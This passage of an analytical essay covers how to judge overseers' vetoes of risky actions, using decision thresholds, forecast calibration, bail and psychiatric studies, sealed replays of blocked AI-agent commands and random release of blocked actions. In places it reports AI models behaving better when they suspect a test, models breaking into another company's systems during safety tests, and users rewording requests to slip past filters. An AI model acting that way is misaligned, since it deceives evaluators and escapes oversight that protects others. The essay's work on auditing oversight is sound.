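Filling in the last field commits the overseer before critics reply. Anthropic ran nearly this test in June and found that weaker models could do the same things. If officials had filled in the field on the day of the order, that result would have obliged them to end the veto or give another reason for it. The field for the exact action would also have shown that the version restored in July, with its new classifier, was not the one described in the June forecast.

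Officials with secret evidence could still have filled in such a record and kept it private, because an overseer can learn from an unpublished forecast.

### From a probability to a decision

A forecast of 3 percent doesn't settle whether to block. That also depends on how bad the harm would be and how much people would lose by going without the action. Let *p* be the probability that the action does harm if it goes ahead, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking an action that would have been harmless. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

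*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the harm is 99 times as bad as a needless veto, *L* = 99*B* and the threshold is 1 percent. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

Doctors have used this rule since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applied it to deciding when to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example in which a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe complications, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour. Finding and treating a cancer therefore lowers the percentage by 80 points and needless surgery raises it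 by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 percent.

A threshold of 31 percent would have produced the fewest wrong classifications, but that criterion treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. In the study's data, 41 percent of the tumours were malignant. For every 1,000 such patients, lowering the threshold from 31 to 6 percent would catch about 41 more cancers and add about 142 false alarms. Using the weights above, the benefit of the extra cancers caught is 3,280 and the harm from the extra false alarms is 710.

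Wynants and colleagues stress that the threshold is not part of the model. A hospital with a long waiting list, where false alarms do more harm because they delay other patients, can use the same forecast as a hospital with no waiting list but set a different threshold. In 2013, American heart specialists lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a government task force later raised it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly says that software classifiers should estimate probabilities first and account for the consequences of each decision afterwards.

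Keeping the steps apart also prevents overseers from counting a harm's severity twice. An overseer may give a higher probability because the harm is so bad, and then apply a low threshold for the same reason. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors may use one event, such as a new blood clot, both to define the disease and to value the treatment that prevents it.

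The formula can also be reversed to show the ratio that an existing threshold implies, which is *L*/*B* = (1 − threshold)/threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A team that blocks at 5 percent treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one that blocks at 0.1 percent treats it as 999 times as bad. Many overseers have never stated such a ratio, and some would be surprised by the one their threshold implies. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that medical guidelines often use thresholds that are easy to remember, which exposes some patients to extra risk.

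### Partial and temporary vetoes

The simple formula assumes that blocking removes the whole risk. In the hypothetical record for Fable 5, a veto lowers the probability only from 3 percent to 2, which removes a third of the risk, so *L* should shrink to a third of its value. With *L* originally 99*B*, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 1/34, or 2.9 percent. The 3 percent forecast, three times the old threshold, barely exceeds the new one. If the probability under a veto were 2.5 percent instead of 2, the veto would do more harm than good. For an AI model with close competitors, the risk that remains after a veto can therefore matter more than the risk the overseer set out to prevent.

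For a temporary veto, *B* grows with each day of delay. Suppose that the harm is 1,000 times as bad as one day's delay, and that engineers can use the delay to remove the danger. A one-day hold is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.1 percent. A 30-day hold needs a probability above 2.9 percent, and a one-year hold needs one above 27 percent. A warning strong enough to justify a hold of a few days may be far too weak to justify a hold of a year, which is a good reason to give a veto an expiry date. If nobody can fix anything during the delay, the hold only postpones the harm, and even a short one may not be worthwhile.

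Short holds make most sense when they allow time to gather information. The 1980 medical paper set two thresholds because a doctor can often run a test before deciding. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats immediately if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. An overseer can similarly allow actions with clearly low risk, block those with clearly high risk, and hold the rest only while running a test that could change the decision. The width of the middle range should depend on how reliable the test is and how burdensome it is.

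### Overseers A and B again

The formula helps explain the earlier example of Overseer A and the stricter Overseer B. The total loss from misses and false alarms is 10*L* + 160*B* for Overseer A and 2*L* + 552*B* for Overseer B, where *B* is still the benefit lost through one false alarm. The totals are equal when 8*L* = 392*B*, or *L* = 49*B*.

| How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm | Total cost of Overseer A, in false alarms | Total cost of Overseer B, in false alarms |
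|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 572 |
| 49 | 650 | 650 |
| 200 | 2,160 | 952 |

Suppose Overseer B blocks everything Overseer A blocks, plus 400 other actions. Of those 400, 8 are harmful, and that 2 percent rate is exactly the threshold when *L* = 49*B*. The two overseers might correctly agree that each of the 400 actions has a 2 percent chance of doing harm. They would still disagree about whether to block if one thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the other thinks it is as bad as 200.

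Much of the argument about over-cautious overseers is of this kind, and evidence about calibration cannot settle it. But a rough range for *L*/*B* can narrow it. If the ratio is between 20 and 200, the threshold is between 4.8 and 0.5 percent. Both sides should then agree to block an action with a 10 percent risk and to allow one with a 0.1 percent risk, and they need to argue only about actions whose risk falls between the two thresholds. Wynants and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers ask people for the largest and smallest number of false alarms they would accept to find one real case.

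It also matters whom they ask. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' view matters more. With most vetoes, *L* and *B* fall on different people. A company loses sales when a regulator delays its product, while strangers get hurt if the regulator approves a dangerous one. Even an overseer that forecasts very well has no special authority on how to weigh one group's loss against the other's.

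### How well people and AI systems forecast

The probability in the record is only useful if overseers can estimate such probabilities reasonably well. The most relevant evidence on professionals is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored more than 1,500 forecasts that Canadian government analysts had made over about six years. The analysts were good at separating events that happened from events that did not, and at matching their probabilities to the actual frequencies. Many of their forecasts had the features of a usable record. For example, Mandel's description of the work in *Policy Options* includes a forecast that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

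The analysts were mostly underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50 percent. At the low end of the scale, underconfidence inflates risks. If an analyst says 10 percent for events that happen 4 percent of the time, an overseer who relies on that analyst and has a 5 percent threshold would block actions that should go ahead. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* suggests that constantly warning analysts against overconfidence may make their underconfidence worse. Mandel and Barnes showed that an agency can correct the bias by adjusting the stated probabilities to match past results, but an overseer has no past results for the actions it blocked.

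Participants in forecasting tournaments make the opposite error, but a small one. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that participants were overconfident by about 3 percent, and that training and teamwork together cut this to 1 percent.

People who want a project to go ahead can forecast far less accurately. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared medical trial leaders' predictions about their own trials with the results. On average, they gave their trials a 72 percent chance of finishing on time and a 79 percent chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 13 percent finished on time and 43 percent recruited enough. Their Brier scores on both questions were worse than if they had always said 50 percent. They were overoptimistic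 despite knowing their trials better than anyone, so an overseer should be wary of relying on a proposer's estimate of either the risk or the benefit of an action.

An AI system could supply a second opinion, and the best ones now forecast public questions about as well as very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The choice of system still matters. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

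In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had acknowledged this and planned a new human round for the autumn. Some of the benchmark's questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters, human and AI, would have scored better by copying the price, and that none had clearly beaten it. This criticism matters more for vetoes than the age of the human forecasts, because an overseer deciding whether to release a new model usually has no market price to copy.

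These contests measure overall accuracy on questions that organisers chose because the answer would soon be known. They don't show whether harms that an AI system rates at 1 percent happen about one time in 100. Capable models can also be poorly calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 study by Nel, in which the leading models of the time were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. An AI forecast is still worth recording as a check on the overseer's own number, particularly if the system hasn't seen that number. The case for letting it replace the overseer's judgement on unusual harms is much weaker.

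### How overseers can misuse the record

An overseer who has already decided to block can work backwards and write down whatever probability clears the threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, an overseer who believes the risk is 0.1 percent only has to write 1.1 percent. When *L* = 99*B*, blocking the action loses about nine-tenths of the benefit *B* on average. Yet even if the outcome became known, the lie would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so scoring would hardly discourage it. It helps to have one person estimate the probability and another set the threshold, and to ask for the estimate first. If an office's forecasts cluster just above its threshold, or a company's estimates of its own risk always fall just below it, someone should look into why.

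Loose definitions of harm cause a different problem, because almost any event can confirm the forecast. "A security incident involving the model" will certainly happen to a product with millions of users, and an overseer could point to the first stolen password as proof. A definition can also be so narrow that nothing would satisfy it, for example by requiring an attacker to confess to using the model. The organisers of the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied required questions precise enough for judges to record an outcome. Ordinary professional forecasts are often less precise. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up to the Canadian study, the researchers could assign a probability to only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. A simple check is to give the definition and a few invented news reports to two outsiders and see whether they agree on which reports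 describe the harm.

Overseers are most likely to leave blank the field for the loss caused by delay, because that loss falls on other people and takes effort to estimate. A blank counts as *B* = 0 in the formula, which makes the threshold zero, so the overseer should block anything with the slightest chance of doing harm. An overseer who never asks about delay is following that rule, though few would defend it openly. The applicant can supply a figure but has an incentive to exaggerate it, so the overseer should ask for something countable, such as the number of patients waiting for a drug or the number of security teams that have lost access to a tool.

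## Estimating what blocked actions would have done

An overseer could test the forecasts behind its vetoes by allowing a random sample of the actions it would otherwise block, but many overseers can't or won't do that. They can still learn about their false alarms when a court overturns a veto or another overseer allows the same action. In software, unlike in medicine, an overseer can also run the blocked action in a copy of the system where it can do no damage.

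### When a court overturns the vetoes

In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Johnnie Baxstrom equal protection of the law by holding him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ended. The state then moved 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. Each had been certified as mentally ill and dangerous by two psychiatrists, and they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals.

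Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20 percent of the patients assaulted anyone over the next four and a half years, even counting attacks that caused no injury. Of the 967 patients, 24 returned to a secure hospital.

The ruling makes a good test because it applied to every patient in the group, regardless of how dangerous each one was, so the outcomes describe the whole group. An overseer who reverses vetoes voluntarily will usually start with the cases that look safest, or wait until the applicant has changed something, as the FDA often does with rejected drugs. The outcomes of those reversals make the original vetoes look worse than they were.

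But many of the patients stayed in ordinary hospitals rather than being released, so the 20 percent figure partly describes how they behaved under staff supervision. They had also grown older, and a forecast that was wrong about a man at 50 may have been right about him at 35. The result is better evidence against keeping these patients in secure hospitals in 1966 than against the original decisions to send them there.

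Knowing the outcomes made it possible to identify a better rule. In a sample of 98 patients whom the ordinary hospitals later released into the community, 14 behaved violently, and 11 of those 14 were among the 36 patients who were under 50 and had more serious criminal records. Detaining only those 36 would have prevented most of the violence with 25 false alarms, whereas the old policy had detained all 98.

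Four false alarms for each correct forecast might be tolerable if the harm were bad enough. It would be a more serious problem if the people psychiatrists call dangerous were no more violent than the people they call safe. The Baxstrom data could not test this because psychiatrists had called all of those patients dangerous. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza therefore followed New York defendants who were unfit to stand trial, only some of whom court psychiatrists had judged dangerous. After the defendants were released, police arrested 13 of the 96 judged dangerous (14 percent) and 11 of the 70 others (16 percent) for a violent crime. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but these forecasts gave the courts no reason to treat the two groups differently.

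A team led by Harry Kozol in Massachusetts had reached the opposite conclusion in a study of mostly convicted sex offenders. Only 8 percent of the patients it recommended for release went on to commit violent offences, compared with 34.7 percent of the 49 patients it considered dangerous who got out anyway. Steadman points out that the groups had different amounts of time to offend. Among treated patients, the "safe" ones had been free for 5 to 11 months and the "dangerous" ones for 18 to 24 months. A study comparing overturned vetoes with approved actions needs to follow both for the same length of time.

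Steadman (2000) recalls in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* that critics sometimes "heatedly contested" the four-to-one finding, and that other researchers ran a similar study in Pennsylvania after a similar ruling. The psychologist John Monahan concluded from the early research that clinicians were right in at most one in three predictions of violence among institutionalised patients with a violent past.

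### Strict and lenient judges

Court orders that empty a whole category of hospital are rare, and evidence more often comes from disagreement among overseers, since one may block an action that another would have allowed. If cases are assigned to overseers at random, stricter and more lenient overseers review similar cases, so differences in their results come from their decisions.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduces a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 miss court, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 9 miss court. To test whether a computer model would do better than the stricter judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, because they know whether each of them missed court. The model ranks these people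 by risk, and the researchers remove the ten it ranks highest, as if it had jailed them. That leaves 80 people, the same number the stricter judge released. If six of the ten had missed court, six absences remain, compared with nine under the stricter judge.

The procedure only adds vetoes to those the lenient judge had already made, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

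The same two judges also provide an estimate of false alarms. The stricter judge jailed ten more people and prevented three absences, so about seven of the ten extra vetoes were needless. This assumes that the stricter judge would jail everyone the lenient one would, plus some others. If the two disagree about who is dangerous, seven is a net figure that mixes several kinds of case.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to bail in New York City, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants. The other judges jailed an average of 13 more people per 100, and missed appearances were 18.7 percent lower.

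By a rough calculation from those figures, about one in five of the extra people jailed would have missed court, and the rest were false alarms. Vetoes with that many false alarms make sense only if a missed court date is at least four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, and the average jail stay was about two months.

Many of these false alarms arose partly because judges ranked defendants' risk poorly, and not only because their threshold was strict. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have reached their actual jailing rate by taking all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, as ranked by the researchers' model, but only a third came from that group. If the stricter judges as a whole had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same fall in missed appearances by jailing about 6 more people per 100 instead of 13.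 The model's predictions also held up for the riskiest 1 percent of defendants. Judges released almost half of them, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

The method fails if strict and lenient overseers receive different cases. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found that the defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. The method also fails if lenient judges are unusually good at spotting danger that the records don't show, since the people they release would then be safer than other people with similar records. To check this, the researchers trained a model on the lenient judges' cases and used it to predict outcomes for the people whom stricter judges released. On average, the predictions matched the actual outcomes.

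A harder limit is that the evidence doesn't cover actions that even the most lenient overseer would block. The New York comparison gives no outcomes for the 17.1 percent of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard statistical corrections work only if every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so nobody learns what they would have done if released.

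De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps by treating the experts' verdict as correct wherever experts almost always agree. That may be sensible for training software to assist competent staff, but it would be circular in an audit of the staff, because it assumes there are no false alarms in exactly the cases where no outcome could reveal them. Experts can share a mistaken belief, as the psychiatrists in New York apparently did.

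Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the differences between overseers to train a new model as well as to test an existing one. An AI company whose staff take turns approving risky actions by software agents could do the same with its approval records. The method is less suited to a single classifier that screens every request, because there is no more lenient overseer to compare it with. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 look for software flaws while Fable 5 refused, but comparing the two could be misleading because customers choose which model to use, so the models may have received different kinds of requests.

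### Places that allowed the same action

Even when every overseer in one country or company blocks an action, another country or company may allow it, so its effects can be observed there. Birth defects in countries that sold thalidomide showed that the United States was right to block it. Such comparisons can also reveal false alarms. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate, and the health of people in countries that kept it is the best available evidence of what harm Americans avoided or what benefits they missed.

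Comparing with a place that allowed the action assumes that it would have had the same effect where it was blocked. That is doubtful if the place that allowed it also monitored more closely, as Britain did with new drugs. An American regulator who copied only Britain's leniency might have seen more harm than Britain did. It also helps to compare changes over time, not just levels. If a disease becomes more common in the country that allows a product, but increases equally in the country that bans it, the product is probably not the cause.

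Vetoes can also change outcomes in the comparison group. Repairs for the year 2000 bug, for example, also protected countries that had done little to prepare, which made the repairs look wasteful. With AI systems, the comparison can instead overstate the harm that vetoes prevented. When one company's model refuses to help criminals, some of them will turn to a more permissive rival, which will then see more misuse than the cautious company would have seen if both had allowed the requests.

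A quicker way to assess a veto on a whole AI model is to look at what models already on the market can do, as Anthropic did after the June order against Fable 5. This shows whether the veto removes much capability from the world. It is little help in estimating how often people use that capability to do harm, because victims of fraud or hacking usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

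### Replaying the action in a sealed copy

The operator of a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by issuing commands, can often estimate what a blocked command would have done by running it on a copy of the system. A drug regulator can't do the same, because giving patients a rejected drug can't be undone. Suppose an overseer blocks an agent's command to delete some files. The operator restores a copy of the system as it stood just before the command, isolates it from the outside world and lets the command run. The veto was a false alarm if only temporary files disappear, and correct if the customer database is deleted too. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the operator should run the copy several times and let the agent continue for a while after the blocked step.

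*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) combined replay with twin tasks. Each of its 24 task templates has two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy or a message from the owner. That fact makes the same action authorised in one version and forbidden in the other. An overseer who blocks the action in both versions is reacting to the kind of action and ignoring whether anyone permitted it. The tools are mock-ups, so nothing real can break, and the environment records whether the agent broke the rule.

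The researchers restarted each task from just before the critical action, with and without their safeguard, and followed the agent for another 6 to 12 turns. This shows whether a veto prevented a violation or only postponed it, and whether legitimate work got finished. The filter they tested flagged 84 to 98 percent of the forbidden actions, depending on the model, and 7 to 14 percent of the same actions when they were authorised, a comparison that overseers in the real world can seldom make.

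Twin tasks measure whether an overseer applies a rule correctly, but not whether the rule is good, because an authorised action can do damage and a forbidden one can be harmless. To measure harm, a company has to carry out the action in the copy and observe the consequences.

Some consequences can't occur in a sealed copy of the system. If the blocked command would have published a password, the replay looks harmless because nobody in the copy can misuse it. The same is true of an email that would have misled a customer or a trade that would have moved a market. Replay works best when the damage would occur inside the copied system. When a replay shows no harm, the veto should count as a false alarm only if the harm named in the veto record could have happened in the copy.

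The agent may also notice that it is in a copy. Evaluators already report that models recognise tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make correct vetoes look like false alarms. This can affect any run in which the agent has to choose its next step, but not the replay of a single recorded command, which does the same thing whatever the agent suspects. An operator can check for the problem by rerunning tasks in the copy that the overseer had allowed, and comparing the agent's behaviour with the original runs. If the agent behaves noticeably better in the copy, the copy is a poor guide to the blocked tasks too.

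Isolating the copy from outside systems also matters, because a dangerous action replayed in a leaky copy can affect real systems. During safety tests, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

A chatbot's operator can generate the answer that a filter blocked and have an expert read it in private. This shows what the user would have received, but not what they would have done with it.

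### Assuming the best and the worst

When none of these comparisons is available, an auditor can still set limits on the number of false alarms. Overseer A blocked 200 of 1,000 actions, so it raised between 0 and 200 false alarms.

A range that wide is not useful, but modest evidence can narrow it enough. Suppose reviewers read the files on A's 200 vetoes and agree that 90 of the actions were plainly harmless and 20 plainly dangerous, but can't decide about the other 90. The number of false alarms must then be between 90 and 180. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, A's vetoes were worthwhile as a group so long as more than 4 of the 200 actions would have done harm. The 20 plainly dangerous actions already exceed that threshold, so the vetoes were worthwhile as a group whatever the undecided actions would have done. A should still stop blocking the kind of action that made up the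 90 harmless ones.

Adding the stricter Overseer B also narrows the range. If actions are randomly assigned to A or B, both review roughly equal numbers of harmful ones. A let through 10 harmful actions and B let through 2, so B blocked about 8 more than A. Since A blocked between 0 and 200, B blocked between about 8 and 208, and the rest of B's 600 vetoes were false alarms.

| | Range with no assumptions | Range if both review similar actions | True number in the example |
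|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A's false alarms | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 | 160 |
| Overseer B's false alarms | 0 to 600 | 392 to 592 | 552 |

The auditor now knows that most of B's vetoes were needless, without seeing any of their outcomes. The auditor learns nothing new about A's vetoes, because that would require comparing A with a still more lenient colleague. With real data, the misses would also vary by chance, and a gap as small as 10 versus 2 would leave the limits of B's range uncertain by several cases.

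In their boldest claim, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent with the same number in jail, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent with no more missed dates. Unlike contraction, this policy frees some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released. The guess would be too favourable if, for example, judges had noticed gang tattoos that the records left out. The researchers therefore tested their claim against a worst case.

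So they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gains shrank, but either missed dates would still fall by about 14 percent or the number of people in jail would fall by about 19 percent. Much of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the records already showed what those people did.

### Why a good warning system seems to get worse

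Warnings that leave the decision to staff raise a related problem, because how staff respond changes the outcome. The sepsis alerts looked wrong when treatment worked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a forecast that a patient will be readmitted prompts help to keep the patient at home.

The effect on a model's scores can be large. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100 of them, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Of the other 900, 18 would deteriorate. Staff begin to treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment prevents 30 of the 50 deteriorations.

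| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff treat every patient with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 100 with an alert | 50 | 20 |
| Deteriorations among the 900 without one | 18 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that come true | 50% | 20% |
| Share of all deteriorations that had an alert | 74% | 53% |

The model is as good as before, but both of its scores have dropped. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this apparent decline in 2019 and warned that refitting the model to recent data may not be the best response. In the example, refitting would give patients with an alert a risk of 20 percent, which is correct only while staff keep treating them. If 20 percent is too low to trigger an alert, staff will stop the treatment and the deteriorations will return.

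*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes a correction that adds the prevented harms back in. It multiplies a separate estimate of how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk by the number of additional patients treated since the alerts began. In the example, the treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and 100 more patients get it, so it prevents 30 deteriorations. Adding those to the 20 that happened gives the model's true hit rate, 50 in 100. Patients without an alert need no correction, as long as the model influences staff only through its alerts.

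In simulations, the uncorrected hit rate was off by about 65 percent of its true value once the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, while the corrected rate stayed close to the truth. But the researchers built those simulations to fit the method's assumptions. In a real hospital, the estimate of the treatment's effect could be wrong because doctors treat the sickest patients first, and no test can rule out every hidden difference between treated and untreated patients.

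The correction is least useful for an absolute veto. When staff act on a warning, some patients still deteriorate and others go untreated, so their outcomes provide some evidence for the estimate. A veto that always works leaves no harm among the blocked actions. The overseer then has to assume how many harms to add back, which is the number they wanted to estimate, and the formula just returns that assumption.

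A model's accuracy can also rise because using it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives the example of a medical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better than before. A centre that had previously treated everyone should therefore take the improved accuracy as a sign of harm.

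Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that make a separate forecast for each possible treatment, rather than a single forecast that ignores treatment. A veto record does the same by including one probability for allowing the action and another for blocking it. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice. A drop in the model's apparent accuracy may mean the advice is working if doctors nearly always follow it, but treatment can't explain the drop if they mostly ignore it.

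In the hardest case, as in the lending example, people change their behaviour in response to the model and some outcomes are also missing. Researchers have only begun to work on this problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* treats training the next model only on accepted cases as the naive solution, because the previous model both influenced and selected those people. An AI company faces the same problem when users reword their requests to get past a filter and it then retrains the filter on the requests that got through.

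### Matching the method to the veto

| Veto | Method to try first | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases shared among several reviewers, as with bail | Compare strict reviewers with lenient ones | There is no evidence on cases that every reviewer blocks |
| A group of vetoes that a court strikes down together | Follow everyone the ruling covers, for equal periods | Milder restrictions may remain, and people or products may have changed |
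| A product on sale elsewhere, such as a drug | Compare outcomes with places that allow it | Users and monitoring differ, and effects cross borders |
| A command from a software agent | Replay it in a sealed copy | Harm to outsiders doesn't show, and the agent may notice the test |
| A chatbot request that a filter refused | Have experts read the request and the blocked answer | The user's intentions stay unknown |
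| A warning that staff may act on | Add back the harm that their response prevented | The estimated effect of the response may be wrong |
| A single order against one product | Test whether products already available do the same | The test covers only the harm someone thought to test |

Using two methods with different weaknesses is more informative than taking a larger sample with one. A company that blocks an agent's commands could replay 100 of them in a copy of its system and have reviewers judge the same 100 without seeing the results. Disagreements would show where the copy leaves something out or the reviewers are too cautious. The range from best case to worst is worth calculating for every row because it shows how much of the final estimate comes from observed outcomes and how much from assumptions.

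Some vetoes fit none of the rows in the table. If every overseer blocks a type of action everywhere and the feared harm can't occur in a simulation, anywhere from none to all of these vetoes could be false alarms. More analysis of the same records won't narrow that range, so overseers must either accept the uncertainty or let a few of the actions happen.

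## Letting a random share of blocked actions go ahead

Random release means letting a small, randomly chosen share of blocked actions go ahead so that people can see what those actions do. The overseer decides as usual and records its forecast before a lottery overrides a few of the vetoes.

The actions to release have to be chosen at random, because anyone choosing them would be influenced by their own opinions. If the overseer released the ten actions it felt least sure about blocking, the results would apply only to doubtful vetoes, and if applicants could lobby for release, persistent applicants would be overrepresented. A lottery gives every blocked action a known chance of release, so the released actions differ from the rest only by luck, even in ways that nobody recorded. The effect of luck can be large, but it is easy to calculate.

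### What ten releases reveal about Overseer A

Overseer A blocked 200 of 1,000 actions, and 40 of those 200 would have done serious harm, though A doesn't know that. Suppose A lets a random 5 percent of the blocked actions go ahead. That releases ten actions, and on average two of them do serious harm. Each released action represents 20 blocked ones, so A multiplies by 20 and estimates that 40 of its vetoes were correct and 160 were false alarms.

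That estimate is exactly right, but A would often get a less accurate one. About one time in ten, the draw would include no harmful actions, and A would conclude that all 200 vetoes were needless. About one time in nine, it would include four or more, and A would estimate that 80 or more of the 200 actions were harmful. The typical error in a share *p* estimated from *n* releases is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 10, this error is 0.126, or about 25 of the 200 actions.

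After seeing two harms in ten releases, A can say with 95 percent confidence only that between 3 and 56 percent of its blocked actions, or between 5 and 111 of them, were harmful. Even a range this wide can settle whether the vetoes were worthwhile. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, A's vetoes break even at 4 harmful actions, just below the bottom of the range. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the break-even number is about 18, which is inside the range, so A still can't tell.

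Releasing more blocked actions narrows the range. The table assumes that a fifth of the blocked actions are harmful and that the random sample contains exactly that share.

| Vetoes and release rate | Actions released | Harms let through | 95 percent range for the harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 5 percent | 10 | 2 | 3 to 56 percent |
| 200 at 20 percent | 40 | 8 | 9 to 36 percent |
| 2,000 at 5 percent | 100 | 20 | 13 to 29 percent |
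| 8,000 at 5 percent | 400 | 80 | 16 to 24 percent |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many releases and causes about four times as many harms. An overseer that blocks many actions can get a precise estimate at a lower release rate than one that blocks few, but the same precision takes the same number of releases, so just as many people are hurt.

### Fraud filters and loans

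Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has used random release to check its fraud filter. The filter scores each payment for risk and blocks those above a cut-off, such as 50 out of 100. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes engineers retraining the filter after a year without any releases. The retrained filter performs much worse, mainly because the old one has kept most of the fraud out of the training data.

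The talk's remedy is to let through 5 percent of the payments that the filter would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, the filter flags 100,000 of a million payments, 5,000 of those go through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud. So about 80 percent of the flagged payments, or 80,000, are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the cut-off, so the filter catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89 percent. With 5,000 releases, the typical error in the 80 percent figure is about half a percentage point, compared with almost 13 points for Overseer A. Engineers can also test any number of new filters on the same released payments, as long as they count each payment 20 times.

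Releasing a flat 5 percent of blocked payments loses too much money on those that are almost certainly fraud. Manapat recommends a higher release rate just above the cut-off, where the filter is least sure, and a very low one for the highest fraud scores. Each released payment is then weighted by one divided by its chance of release.

Overseer A could do the same. Suppose 100 of its vetoes are borderline and 5 of those actions are harmful, while the other 100 are clearer and 35 are harmful. A flat 5 percent rate releases five of each. If A instead releases 15 borderline actions and 2 clear ones, the expected number of harms falls from 2 to about 1.5. The typical error in the estimated number of harmful borderline actions also falls, from about 10 to about 5. But each released clear case now counts for 50, so the typical error in the estimated total of harmful actions rises from about 23 to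 about 34. Stripe had this problem on a larger scale. A released payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts for 10,000, and the filter's measured accuracy jumped whenever one of these entered or left the 90-day window. A should use uneven rates if it wants to know where to put its threshold, and a flat rate if it wants to know its total number of false alarms.

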